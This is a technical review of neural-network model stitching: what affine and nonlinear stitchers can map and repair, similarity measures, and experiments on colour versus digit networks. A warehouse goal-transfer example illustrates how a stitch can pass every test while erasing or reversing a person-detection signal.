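The derivation requires only that the cluster centres be affinely independent, whatever the clusters represent. This takes at least $K-1$ dimensions, so ten classes need nine, and many layers have hundreds. Centres placed at random in enough dimensions are affinely independent with probability one, which helps explain how Smith and colleagues could stitch clusters of random noise into trained image classifiers.

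For an example in two dimensions, suppose the warehouse has coloured floor markings and the new network's activations cluster by colour, with centres at (0, 0) for red, (1, 0) for green and (0, 1) for blue. The old network's later layers choose whichever of three targets is nearest: (0, 0) for turning left, (4, 0) for going straight and (0, 2) for turning right. If red marks left turns, green marks straight stretches and blue marks right turns, the stitcher

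$$T(z_1, z_2) = (4z_1,\; 2z_2)$$

produces the correct command every time. Now suppose the company repaints the floor so that red means straight, green means right and blue means left. With the same two networks, the stitcher

$$T'(z_1, z_2) = (4 - 4z_1 - 4z_2,\; 2z_1)$$

is also always correct. All six ways of assigning colours to commands work. A perfect score therefore cannot show that the new network recognises corners, even if the old one did.

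Real clusters have some spread. The map sends an activation $c_k + \varepsilon$ to $t_k + W\varepsilon$, so it moves or stretches the noise along with the centres. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. Under $T$, the decision boundary nearest to the red centre is 0.5 away in the new network's activation space, and about 3 in 10 million red frames cross it. Under $T'$, it is only 0.35 away, and about 2 in 10,000 cross it. Task-loss matching could recover the lost margin by moving the mapped centres slightly off their targets, but it cannot separate clusters that overlap. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent of red frames lie closer to the green centre than to the red one, and no stitcher can reliably separate them from green frames. Smith and colleagues likewise found that stitching accuracy fell as they spread out their noise clusters.

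Trained classifiers can come close to the noise-free case. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and kept training after the training error had reached roughly zero. Each class's last-layer activations moved closer to their mean. The means approached the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle to more dimensions and always has affinely independent corners. This "neural collapse" happens within a single network and is different from a map collapsing a distinction. It can still endanger a goal. If occupied and empty aisles call for the same command, training may shrink the difference between them before any stitcher is involved.

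Even with many clusters, matching their centres leaves most of a stitcher undetermined. An affine map between two layers of 512 coordinates has 262,656 adjustable numbers, and mapping ten cluster centres to their targets fixes only 5,120 of them, about 2 per cent. Variation within clusters constrains the rest only where it affects the loss. Stitchers for convolutional networks have less freedom, because they usually apply the same smaller affine map at every position in the image.

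### More classes than dimensions

An affine map cannot rearrange clusters freely when there are more than $d+1$ of them. Take four classes A, B, C and D in two dimensions. In the sender, their centres lie in that order around a circle:

$$A = (1,0), \quad B = (0,1), \quad C = (-1,0), \quad D = (0,-1).$$

The receiver uses the same four points but swaps the classes B and C. The sender's centres satisfy $A + C = B + D$, so any affine map $T$ gives $T(A) + T(C) = T(B) + T(D)$. The receiver classifies all four centres correctly only if the coordinates of $T(A)$ and of $T(C)$ each have a positive sum, and those of $T(B)$ and of $T(D)$ each have a negative sum. The two sides of the equation would then have coordinate sums of opposite sign, so they could not be equal. Therefore no affine stitcher gets all four classes right, even though both networks separate them perfectly.

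*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses rearrangements like this to prove a general result. It covers models that score each label by the inner product of an input vector and a label vector, as many classifiers and language models do. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map relates their activations. This need not hold if the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues rearrange the labels and then lengthen the label vectors, which brings the two models' output distributions as close as they like while the activations stay fixed and unrelated by any linear map. The proof requires more labels than dimensions. The paper also reports substantially dissimilar activations in image classifiers of similar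 accuracy.

A language model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than its activations have dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an affine map cannot reassign them all arbitrarily. Neural collapse is also less likely in language models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels and training past zero error among the conditions for collapse, but the labels in ordinary text are noisy because different words can follow the same context. The cluster argument is therefore weaker for next-word prediction than for an image classifier with ten classes.

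### Similarity relative to a task and a reader

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega try to state exactly what a stitch establishes. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the sender's and receiver's activations, and let $Y$ be the task's correct answer. They call the activations functionally similar for the task if, once either one is known, the other adds no information about the answer. In symbols, the conditional mutual informations $I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ and $I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2)$ are both zero.

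This definition allows for readers of unlimited power. A second version limits them to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as linear ones. The uncertainty left by an activation is then the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big].$$

The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is the drop in this loss when the reader gets both activations instead of $Z_1$ alone. The activations are functionally similar under $\mathcal{V}$ if neither adds any usable information to the other.

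To connect this to stitching, Almudévar and Ortega fix the receiver's later layers $h_2$ and a family $\mathcal{S}$ of stitchers. The permitted readers are $h_2$ applied to the receiver's own activation, and $h_2$ applied to the sender's activation after any stitcher in $\mathcal{S}$. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the average loss, they show that

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(h_2 \circ s) - \mathcal{L}(h_2)\Big).$$

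The right-hand side is the stitching penalty of the best possible stitcher, with negative values set to zero. The result follows almost directly from the choice of readers, since no permitted reader can combine the two activations. It also has the same weakness as any average loss, because a distinction that has little effect on the average has little effect on the usable information.

The stronger claim is that, with unlimited readers, $Z_1$ can be stitched into $Z_2$ without loss exactly when $Z_2$ adds no information about the answer once $Z_1$ is known. This assumes that the stitcher can approximate any function and that the receiver's later layers are Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other predictor using $Z_2$ would have a lower loss. In practice, the frozen layers may use $Z_2$ poorly, in which case a sender with less information can match their loss.

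Even under these assumptions, the equivalence holds in only one direction in general. If $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$, a lossless stitch exists, but the converse can fail. Its proof relies on the inference that if $Z_1$ is as informative as $Z_2$, then $Z_2$ adds nothing to it. Suppose half of all frames contain a person, and two networks each report this correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Either report alone leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether someone is there. Passing one network's report unchanged to the other's optimal reader adds no loss, so the stitch is perfect in both directions. But the two reports together leave only 0.258 bits, so each adds 0.211 bits to the other. The networks disagree on 18 per cent of frames, and the old one may detect a person whom the new one misses. The inference is valid if the receiver's activation determines the answer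 exactly, because a $Z_1$ that is equally informative then leaves no uncertainty for $Z_2$ to reduce.

### Stitching in both directions

One successful stitch shows at most that the sender has the information the receiver needs for the task. When the sender and receiver are successive layers of one network, the later layer computes its activation from the earlier one's, so it can itself serve as the forward stitcher. If that layer discards information, the reverse stitch may fail. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the stitched accuracy in each direction by the receiver's own accuracy and use the lower ratio as the similarity score.

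In a comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the difference between the two stitching directions was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* found a similar asymmetry in planning. Stitches involving an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images mostly worked in one simulated environment, but in another, performance dropped sharply when that encoder was the sender.

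To carry a goal over, the company uses only the map from the new network to the old one. Failure in the other direction may just mean that the new network represents distinctions that the old one lacks, which is harmless. Success in both directions supports the broader claim that the two networks are equally informative about the task. The two stitchers don't have to be inverses of each other to succeed, since each is trained and scored separately. De Blanc's two maps, by contrast, had to work together to reproduce each model's dynamics.

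### When the task ignores a distinction

Suppose each network's activation contains a command $D$ and a person signal $P$, which is $+1$ if someone is in the aisle and $-1$ otherwise. As in the laser-scanner example, the later layers read only $D$, so the following stitchers all have zero penalty:

$$(D, P) \mapsto (D, P), \qquad (D, P) \mapsto (D, 0), \qquad (D, P) \mapsto (D, -P).$$

The first preserves the person signal, and the second erases it. The third reverses it, so the transported goal penalises driving into empty aisles and favours driving into occupied ones.

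All three maps also work in the other direction. A round trip would reveal the fault in the second map but not the third, because reversing the signal twice restores it. Comparing information would also miss the third map's fault, because $P$ and $-P$ contain exactly the same information. The measures in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* concern what some decoder could recover, but whether a goal carries over depends on what one particular map delivers to one particular probe.

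Training the stitcher on a finer task can help. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two activations are functionally similar for a task, they are also similar for any coarser task whose answer is a function of the original answer. If the company adds "is a person present?" to the task and trains the stitcher so that the old probe answers this question correctly, erasing or reversing the signal raises the loss. This method requires labels, or at least the old probe's readings on paired recordings, and it covers only the distinctions that someone thought to include.

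The proof that extends this to restricted readers has a gap, because it assumes that equal average loss on the fine task implies equal loss on the coarse one. A receiver might confuse roses with tulips, while the stitched network confuses roses with trucks and has the same average loss. If the coarse task is to tell flowers from vehicles, only the stitched network makes mistakes. In an experiment with 100 image classes grouped into 20 broader ones, stitching scores were nearly always at least as high on the broader classes, so the claim may often hold in practice.

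The finest possible task is to reconstruct the whole input. Direct matching has a related aim, since it tries to reproduce the receiver's whole activation. Insulla and colleagues bound the stitching loss in terms of its error. Let $\tilde A$ be the lowest mean squared error of a linear direct match, $R_2$ the receiver's own squared-error loss, and $\kappa$ a limit on how much the later layers can magnify a change in their input. Their bound simplifies to

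$$R_{\text{stitch}} \le \big(\sqrt{R_2} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\,\big)^2.$$

With $R_2 = 0.04$ and $\tilde A = 0.01$, the bound is 0.16 for $\kappa = 2$ and 1.44 for $\kappa = 10$. A close direct match therefore guarantees good task performance if the later layers do not magnify errors too much. Insulla and colleagues note that good task performance does not guarantee a close direct match.

### What different stitchers can repair

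A more flexible stitcher can correct more differences between networks, so its success says less about how similar they were to begin with.

| Stitcher | Differences it can correct | What it assumes about the encoding | Can it merge two activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | Both networks use the same coordinates and scale | No |
| Orthogonal | Reordering, reflection, rotation | Situations are equally far apart in both networks | No |
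| Rank-$k$ affine | Linear mixing and rescaling within $k$ directions, shifts | Everything that matters fits in $k$ directions | Yes, if they differ only in directions it discards |
| Full-rank affine | Any invertible linear mixing, unequal scaling, shifts | The receiver's coordinates are affine functions of the sender's | No, but it can bring them as close together as it likes |
| Nonlinear | Curved or conditional encodings as well | The information is present in some form | Yes |

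An orthogonal map preserves all distances and angles, as Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey, so it cannot destroy information. But it can still match representations that mean different things in the two networks. The map that reverses $P$ in the last example is a reflection, so it is orthogonal. If two networks both have classes at the corners of a regular simplex, some combination of rotation, reflection and rescaling will produce any permutation of the classes. Csiszárik and colleagues found that on later layers an orthogonal direct match gave the same accuracy as an unrestricted linear one.

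Csiszárik and colleagues also penalised nonzero entries in the stitching matrix, to test whether a few coordinates of one network were enough to reproduce each coordinate of the other. Once 80 to 90 per cent of the entries were zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply. Task-loss matching lost less accuracy, but the networks' coordinates still did not simply correspond one to one. When the matrix's rank was limited to 4, 8 or 16, task-loss matching again did better than direct matching, which keeps the directions with the most variance.

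An affine map can undo any invertible linear re-encoding, which is useful when two networks mix the same signals differently. It can also distort a correct encoding without hurting task performance. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a trained network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the stitcher to lower a standard similarity index while maintaining task performance. The index fell from its maximum of 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially unchanged.

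Affine maps can also overfit. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that when a layer has more dimensions than there are recorded inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank set of activations into any other. This is the cluster derivation with one input per cluster. A map between layers of 512 coordinates could match 500 frames perfectly even if the layers' activations were unrelated, so the company has to score the map on frames it did not use for fitting.

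A sufficiently flexible nonlinear stitcher can map any finite set of distinct activations to any targets, even if the activations are not affinely independent, so it would solve the four-class example above. A theorem uses similar freedom to show that unrestricted alignment maps can match a network to almost any algorithm. In the driving study, the convolutional stitcher's extra flexibility makes it harder to tell how much of its success came from the new network's own encoding.

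A failed stitch is ambiguous too. The sender may lack the information, the right map may lie outside the chosen family, or training may have missed a good map within it. These explanations roughly match Li and Shen's terms for missing information, restricted rules and fitting. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitchers from 50 random starting points and 50 direct-matching solutions, some of the random starts ended in poor solutions, while the direct-matching starts did consistently well. The researchers therefore treat a stitched network's measured performance as a lower bound on what is possible. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* likewise found that large vision models trained on different data and objectives could be stitched reliably with a suitable training method.

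To narrow down the cause, the company can train a flexible reader from scratch on the new network's activations. If the reader reliably finds people in new frames, the information is there and the problem is the map or its training. Using an affine direct match largely rules out a training failure, because least squares has a formula for the best fit to the recorded pairs. The resulting map may still fail at the task if the later layers magnify its small errors.

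## Experiments on networks trained alike and networks trained to use different information

Between 2014 and 2021, three research groups stitched together many pairs of image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that good networks learn similar representations. None of the groups controlled which cues in a picture each network used. Smith and colleagues later controlled the cues and found that they could also stitch together networks that used different ones.

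### Networks trained on the same or similar tasks

As their receiver, Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. Its first answer was wrong for 43 per cent of test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The three senders had a similar design but entirely different weights. One had also learned from ImageNet, one from a collection of scenes called Places, and one from a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi trained each stitching layer on ImageNet labels. Without a stitching layer, the hybrids were wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. With one, their error rates in per cent were:

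| Join at convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images in a generic way and that later layers specialise in their task.

Bansal and colleagues considered two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, successful networks all end up with roughly the same ones. To test which is closer to the truth, they trained pairs of networks from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched each pair at every layer. Stitching raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. They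 conjectured that for natural architectures and data, two runs of the same training procedure almost always give networks that can be stitched together with little added error.

They then stitched together networks trained in different ways. On ImageNet, they stitched networks that had learned their features from unlabelled images into a network trained entirely with labels, and the error rose by at most about 5 percentage points. They also trained a network only to tell animals from objects and stitched it into one trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The first half of its layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, but the later layers did worse. The early layers therefore still contained information that distinguishes cats from dogs, although the training labels had never required it.

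Stitching could also make a receiver more accurate. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and wider senders improved narrower receivers. Bansal and colleagues point out that theory does not guarantee this, because the better network might have learned features that the weaker one could not use. They took the result as evidence that more data and larger networks produce better versions of the same representation.

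In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. With one architecture, accuracy was nearly perfect at most layers, and at the worst join the stitched network kept 80 per cent of the receiver's accuracy. When they stitched together two networks that each judged 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, the result kept at least 99.8 per cent of the receiver's accuracy at every join. An ImageNet network stitched into one of these face networks kept between 99.8 per cent at an early join and 97.0 per cent at the last. Always giving the more common answer would score 87.6 per cent on the same scale, so at the last join the hybrid kept only about three quarters of the face network's advantage over that rule.

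These results are good evidence that separately trained networks often represent the information needed for a task in a form that a simple map can convert. When Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender as a control, they found a large penalty at late joins, so success there depended on what the sender had learned. The penalty was small at early joins, so a successful stitch there is little evidence of learning.

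The stitching results are weaker evidence that the networks used the same cues. Bansal and colleagues cite separate work in which networks trained with and without labels made similar errors and relied on texture and shape to similar degrees. This is evidence that those networks shared cues, but it doesn't come from stitching.

They argue for stitching by comparing it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer lowers its CKA with another network, but a stitcher can discard them. Stitching therefore ignores differences that do not affect the task. That is useful for comparing two classifiers but risky for carrying a goal, because in the warehouse the discarded coordinates might include the "person in the aisle" signal.

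### Colour networks and digit networks

Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, first argued that two networks can reach the same answer from very different information and still stitch together. The larger study with Mannering used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added coloured backgrounds. It trained networks on four versions of the data:

- **Correlated:** each digit always has its own background colour, so either cue gives the answer.
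- **Digit:** colours and digits are paired at random, and the label is the digit.
- **Colour:** the pairing is again random, but the label is the colour.
- **Colour-Only:** the image is a plain colour with no digit, and the label is the colour.

Smith and colleagues used the Digit network as the receiver and trained and tested the stitcher on Correlated images. On its own, the Digit network classified 97.8 per cent of these correctly. With the join before the first of the network's four main blocks, the Colour and Colour-Only senders both raised this to 99.9 per cent. At all five joins, every sender gave higher accuracy than the receiver had alone. By the usual criterion, then, a network trained to recognise colours was fully compatible with one trained to recognise shapes.

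The result does not show whether the hybrid followed colour or shape, because each digit appeared on its usual background colour in the images used to measure accuracy. A network trained on colours may still pass on some information about shape, especially from its early layers, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could separate the explanations by showing the hybrid a 3 on the background colour that normally goes with 7.

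When Smith and colleagues stitched the Digit network to itself, which required no translation, accuracy rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent because the stitcher had learned something from the Correlated images that the Digit network alone was not using. A fairer baseline for the other senders is therefore 99.5 per cent, which the colour senders still beat at that join.

An untrained sender also did better than the unstitched Digit network, though not as well as the trained colour senders. A defender of stitching could reply that the control used by Bansal and colleagues would have caught this, since passing a test that an untrained network also passes is little evidence of what a trained one has learned. Smith and colleagues answer that the control was never a condition for using stitching, and that random layers preserve colour well enough to keep the classes separate. In a related check, a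 linear classifier read plain colours from an untrained network's activations with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer tested. Both points are reasonable, but the experiment shows that a successful stitch is not enough, and anyone who relies on one should at least report the untrained control.

Swapping sender and receiver does not reveal the difference either. At the first join, the Colour network scored 100.0 per cent with or without the Digit network as its sender. Under the two-way measure in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, the pair would count as fully similar for the Correlated task. This is correct for that task, because both networks can supply the answer whenever colour and digit agree.

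The swap also casts doubt on using stitching to rank representations. The Colour-Only sender improved the Digit receiver, and the Digit sender raised the Colour-Only receiver's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent, so by this test each representation would be better than the other. Bansal and colleagues' claim that more data gives a better representation may still be true, but an increase in stitched accuracy does not prove it.

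Penalising large weights in the stitcher did not reliably separate the two kinds of network. With a weak penalty, a colour sender and a digit receiver still scored at least 99.9 per cent at every join. With a penalty ten times as strong, that pair scored higher than the colour network stitched to itself at four of six joins. An even stronger penalty lowered both scores.

### Experiments with no shared cue

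Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the stitching data to rule out leaked shape information. They stitched a Colour-Only network into a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitcher on plain colours. The hybrid classified 100 per cent of the colours correctly at every join, compared with the digit network's usual 99.0 per cent on digits. The digit network's later layers were sorting colours into the ten outputs they had previously used for digits.

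Those two percentages come from different tests, and plain colours are easier to classify than handwriting, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. An untrained sender also reached 100 per cent. But the experiment shows that a stitcher can control a digit network's outputs using colour alone. The Correlated images also made this possible, so the earlier hybrids may well have relied on colour too.

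Another experiment used a single network as both sender and receiver. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and trained a stitcher between the halves with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The hybrid was less accurate than the original network when the halves were joined at an early layer, but matched it when they were joined later. Other shifts gave similar results. The stitcher mapped each digit to the wrong one even though both halves encoded digits identically.

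A warehouse company would not shift its labels by accident. If the driving commands are correct, task-loss matching will penalise a map that confuses left with right, but not one that reverses a person signal that does not affect the commands.

Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender's activations with synthetic clusters. They chose one random vector for each class and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. The stitcher fully succeeded in mapping these clusters into the digit classifier. When they repeated the test with 1,000 clusters and a large ImageNet classifier, the stitcher failed at the first two joins and succeeded at the rest.

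### ImageNet, altered textures and birdsong

The remaining classification experiments used more realistic data. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, so Smith and colleagues paired one with a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the collection in which local texture no longer predicts the class. They also stitched an ImageNet network into a network trained to identify ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. For that test, the images came from ten ImageNet classes, and each class took over one of the birdsong network's outputs. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite direction, but the reported baselines fit this one.)

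The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct. The joins run from early to late.

| Join | Noise to ImageNet | ImageNet to Stylized | Stylized to ImageNet | ImageNet to birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.77 | 58.39 | 10.61 | 15.40 |
| 2 | 4.11 | 58.61 | 11.23 | 19.00 |
| 3 | 96.59 | 61.53 | 17.60 | 25.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 65.31 | 30.26 | 46.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 70.43 | 45.45 | 75.60 |
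| 6 (before the final layer) | 100 | 74.34 | 49.17 | 88.40 |
| Baseline for success | 76.13 | 60.18 | 76.13 | 77.98 |
| Receiver alone on the stitching data | – | 60.18 | 7.15 | 6.59 |

The Stylized network never stitched successfully into the ImageNet network by this baseline, which is the ImageNet network's 76.13 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. The stitching data were stylised pictures, on which the ImageNet network alone scored only 7.15 per cent, and every stitch succeeded when measured against that figure. Neither comparison is very informative. The Stylized network scored 56.18 per cent on the stylised pictures, so a hybrid built on it could not be expected to reach 76.13 per cent. Smith and colleagues also attribute the failure mainly to the Stylized network's weak performance.

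The birdsong result is less dramatic than it looks because the hybrid passed only at the last join, just before a linear final layer. Almost any receiver would have done as well there, so the 88.40 per cent reflects how well the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph.

Smith and colleagues also joined the encoder of a network that reconstructs pictures of clothing to the decoder of one that reconstructs digits. The hybrid turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits, though they judged the results by eye. A receiver's output can therefore look normal when its content has nothing to do with the input.

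### Separable clusters

Smith and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a stitcher can map well-separated clusters to the required targets, whatever the clusters represent. To test this, they widened the noise clusters fed to a digit classifier. As the cluster radius increased from 0.5 to 1.0, the stitched network's accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the classifier on its own.

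The test supports their account, but separability does not fully explain the results. The noise clusters failed at the first two ImageNet joins, and results varied widely when the receiver was a VGG19, another type of image classifier. With one such receiver, accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across repeated attempts. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might help with ImageNet, and that VGG19's larger activation maps may be harder to match with a stitcher that only mixes channels at each position.

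Smith and colleagues also tested whether the receiver processed the senders' activations differently by measuring the activations' numerical rank just after the receiver's first layer. This rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. For joins before the second and third blocks, it differed clearly between the Digit and Correlated senders, even though both stitched successfully. They treat this as further evidence that the two senders had learned different information.

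The difference in rank is weak evidence, because the rank also changed when Smith and colleagues stitched the Digit network to itself, where the sender and receiver had the same information. Some of the difference may therefore come from the stitcher, which can produce activations unlike those the receiver normally gets. Equal ranks would prove little either, as Smith and colleagues say, because two sets of activations can vary in the same number of directions and still represent different things.

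### Which results apply to ordinary stitching

In ordinary stitching, both networks can do the task, and the stitcher trains on that task. Smith and colleagues state that they leave this setting once they remove the digits from the images. The plain-colour, noise, shifted-label and birdsong experiments all give the receiver's outputs new meanings. They show what a stitcher can do, but not that it does so when the labels keep their usual meaning.

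The Colour and Digit networks tested on Correlated images come closest to the ordinary case. Each had trained on different data from the stitcher, unlike in the design of Bansal and colleagues, but both could do the Correlated task unaided. Stitching ImageNet into Stylized is also fairly close, because the two networks share 1,000 classes and the receiver already scores 60.18 per cent on the stitching data. The weakness of this experiment is that nobody knows exactly which cues the two networks use. Smith and colleagues offer their realistic experiments only as support for the controlled ones.

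The evidence against inferring shared cues from successful stitching therefore comes mainly from a simple artificial dataset. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that success *always* indicates the same information, but it remains unknown how often the inference fails for networks trained on rich data.

The Correlated experiment closely resembles the warehouse where a lamp comes on whenever someone enters an aisle. If the new network detected only the lamp, a stitcher trained on ordinary recordings could convert its "lamp on" signal into the old network's "person" signal and pass every test on similar recordings.

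### Replies from the convergence side

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes the finding that as vision and language models get larger, they measure distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. Smith and colleagues reject convergence on such a model as an explanation of their own results, since random noise contains no model of reality. They accept that networks may be converging, but argue that stitching cannot show that they are. They also note that Huh and colleagues use stitching only as supporting evidence, so the hypothesis does not depend on it.

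The structural evidence also has problems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the width and depth of networks inflate common similarity scores. After correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs were close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall geometry, which leaves the question open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones, so structural measures need an untrained comparison, as stitching does.

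Even a high score for neighbour agreement would not show whether a goal transfers between networks. Such scores average over inputs, so two networks could have similar neighbours for nearly every frame but different ones for the few frames that contain people.

Some researchers defend stitching for a narrower purpose. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* calls it a rigorous test of functional interchangeability, and uses agreement about neighbours as a main measure of similarity. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) applies stitching to networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The sender received a reduced description of each jet, and the receiver had fuller input. CKA between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth, but the stitched network's performance barely changed.

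The physics study also shows how much the choice of score matters. The hybrid's retained AUC, which summarises how well it ranks signal above background across all thresholds, was about 0.99, but its background rejection at a fixed threshold was less than half the receiver's. The hybrid did at least as well as the sender stitched to itself, which suggests that the shortfall came from information the sender lacked rather than from the join.

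In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg agree that the similarity found between colour and shape networks is misleading, and attribute this similarity to differences in what each network ignores. A colour network gives nearly the same activation for a 3 and a 7 on the same red background, while a digit network separates them. The Correlated images never include such a pair, so a stitcher trained on them incurs no loss for merging the two digits.

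## Whether a different training objective repairs stitching

In their classification experiments, Smith and colleagues trained every stitcher to predict the correct labels (task-loss matching). A stitcher trained to reproduce the receiver's own activations (direct matching) might have behaved better. Researchers have tested this mainly with sanity checks, comparisons where the right answer is known in advance. Direct matching passes more of these checks than task-loss matching, but it has its own failures, as do compromises between the two.

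### Distant layers that stitch well

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair of them. They joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver, while Bansal and colleagues had joined each layer only to its counterpart. Each sender layer stitched well into every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although the researchers had expected high accuracy only between layers at similar depths. A layer near the end of one network could feed a layer near the start of another, and the hybrid still classified about 90 per cent of images correctly. Joins from an early layer to a much later one did badly. With untrained networks, accuracy was low at nearly all joins.

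One possible explanation is that late layers retain more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, and another is that the stitcher only has to pass on the class. Hernandez and colleagues also proposed a "hacking" hypothesis, in which the stitcher gives the receiver an unrealistic activation that happens to produce the right answer. The cluster argument implies that an affine map could send every cat to roughly the same early-layer activation, which the receiver classifies as a cat. Anything else that activation encodes, such as the background, would then be unrelated to the actual image.

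To test the hacking hypothesis, they trained a second stitcher for each join by direct matching and compared how far each stitcher's output was from the receiver's normal activation. Across their four sets of results, the task-trained stitcher's average squared error was between about 1.7 and 1,000 times the direct one's. They had hoped for a larger and more consistent gap, and did not conclude that the stitchers were hacking the receiver.

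### Can a measure recognise the same layer?

Balogh and Jelasity turned the puzzle into two tests. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random initial weights, it should be the layer at the same position. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eight blocks, and ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer with twelve. Direct matching can be scored by the accuracy of the stitched network or by the error that remains in the matched activations, so they tried both. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer, in per cent:

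| Measure | Same layer, ResNet-18 | Same layer, ViT-Ti | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Random guessing | 12.50 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 8.33 |

With task-loss matching, only 29 of the 120 transformer layers came out as most similar to themselves. Every stitcher started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is matched to itself, so the failures arose during training on the task.

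Direct matching could hardly fail the same-layer test, because the identity map has zero error, which no other layer can beat. The percentages for task-loss matching may make it look worse than it is. Distant layers often scored about as high as the layer itself, so which layer ranked first could depend on a tiny difference in accuracy. The low percentages mean that the scores are too similar to distinguish the layers, not necessarily that a distant layer matched much better.

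The counterpart test is more informative. On ResNet-18, direct matching clearly did better than task-loss matching by either score. On the transformer, direct matching identified the right layer barely more often than guessing when scored by accuracy, and only about a third of the time even when scored by CKA.

### Activations that the receiver never normally sees

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching was producing off-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike any that normal images produce in the receiver. To check, they built a separate detector for each receiver layer. They first trained a classifier to predict an image's class from the receiver's ordinary activations at that layer. If $h_c(z)$ is this classifier's score for class $c$ given activation $z$, the activation's energy is

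$$E(z) = -\log \sum_c e^{h_c(z)}.$$

Energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. The classifier was then trained further, with a penalty whenever an ordinary activation had energy above −25 or an activation from an unrelated image had energy below −7. After this, high energy indicated an unusual activation.

Finally, they measured how well the detector separates stitched activations from the receiver's own, using the AUROC. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than one of the receiver's own, also chosen at random. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two completely.

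Most of the networks stitched with task-loss matching classified images very well, yet many of their values were close to 1. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some later layers produced off-distribution activations even when stitched to themselves. With direct matching, the detector could distinguish the activations from ordinary ones only when accuracy was low. Balogh and Jelasity ruled out image resizing as the cause by repeating the test on a network whose layers all had the same spatial size.

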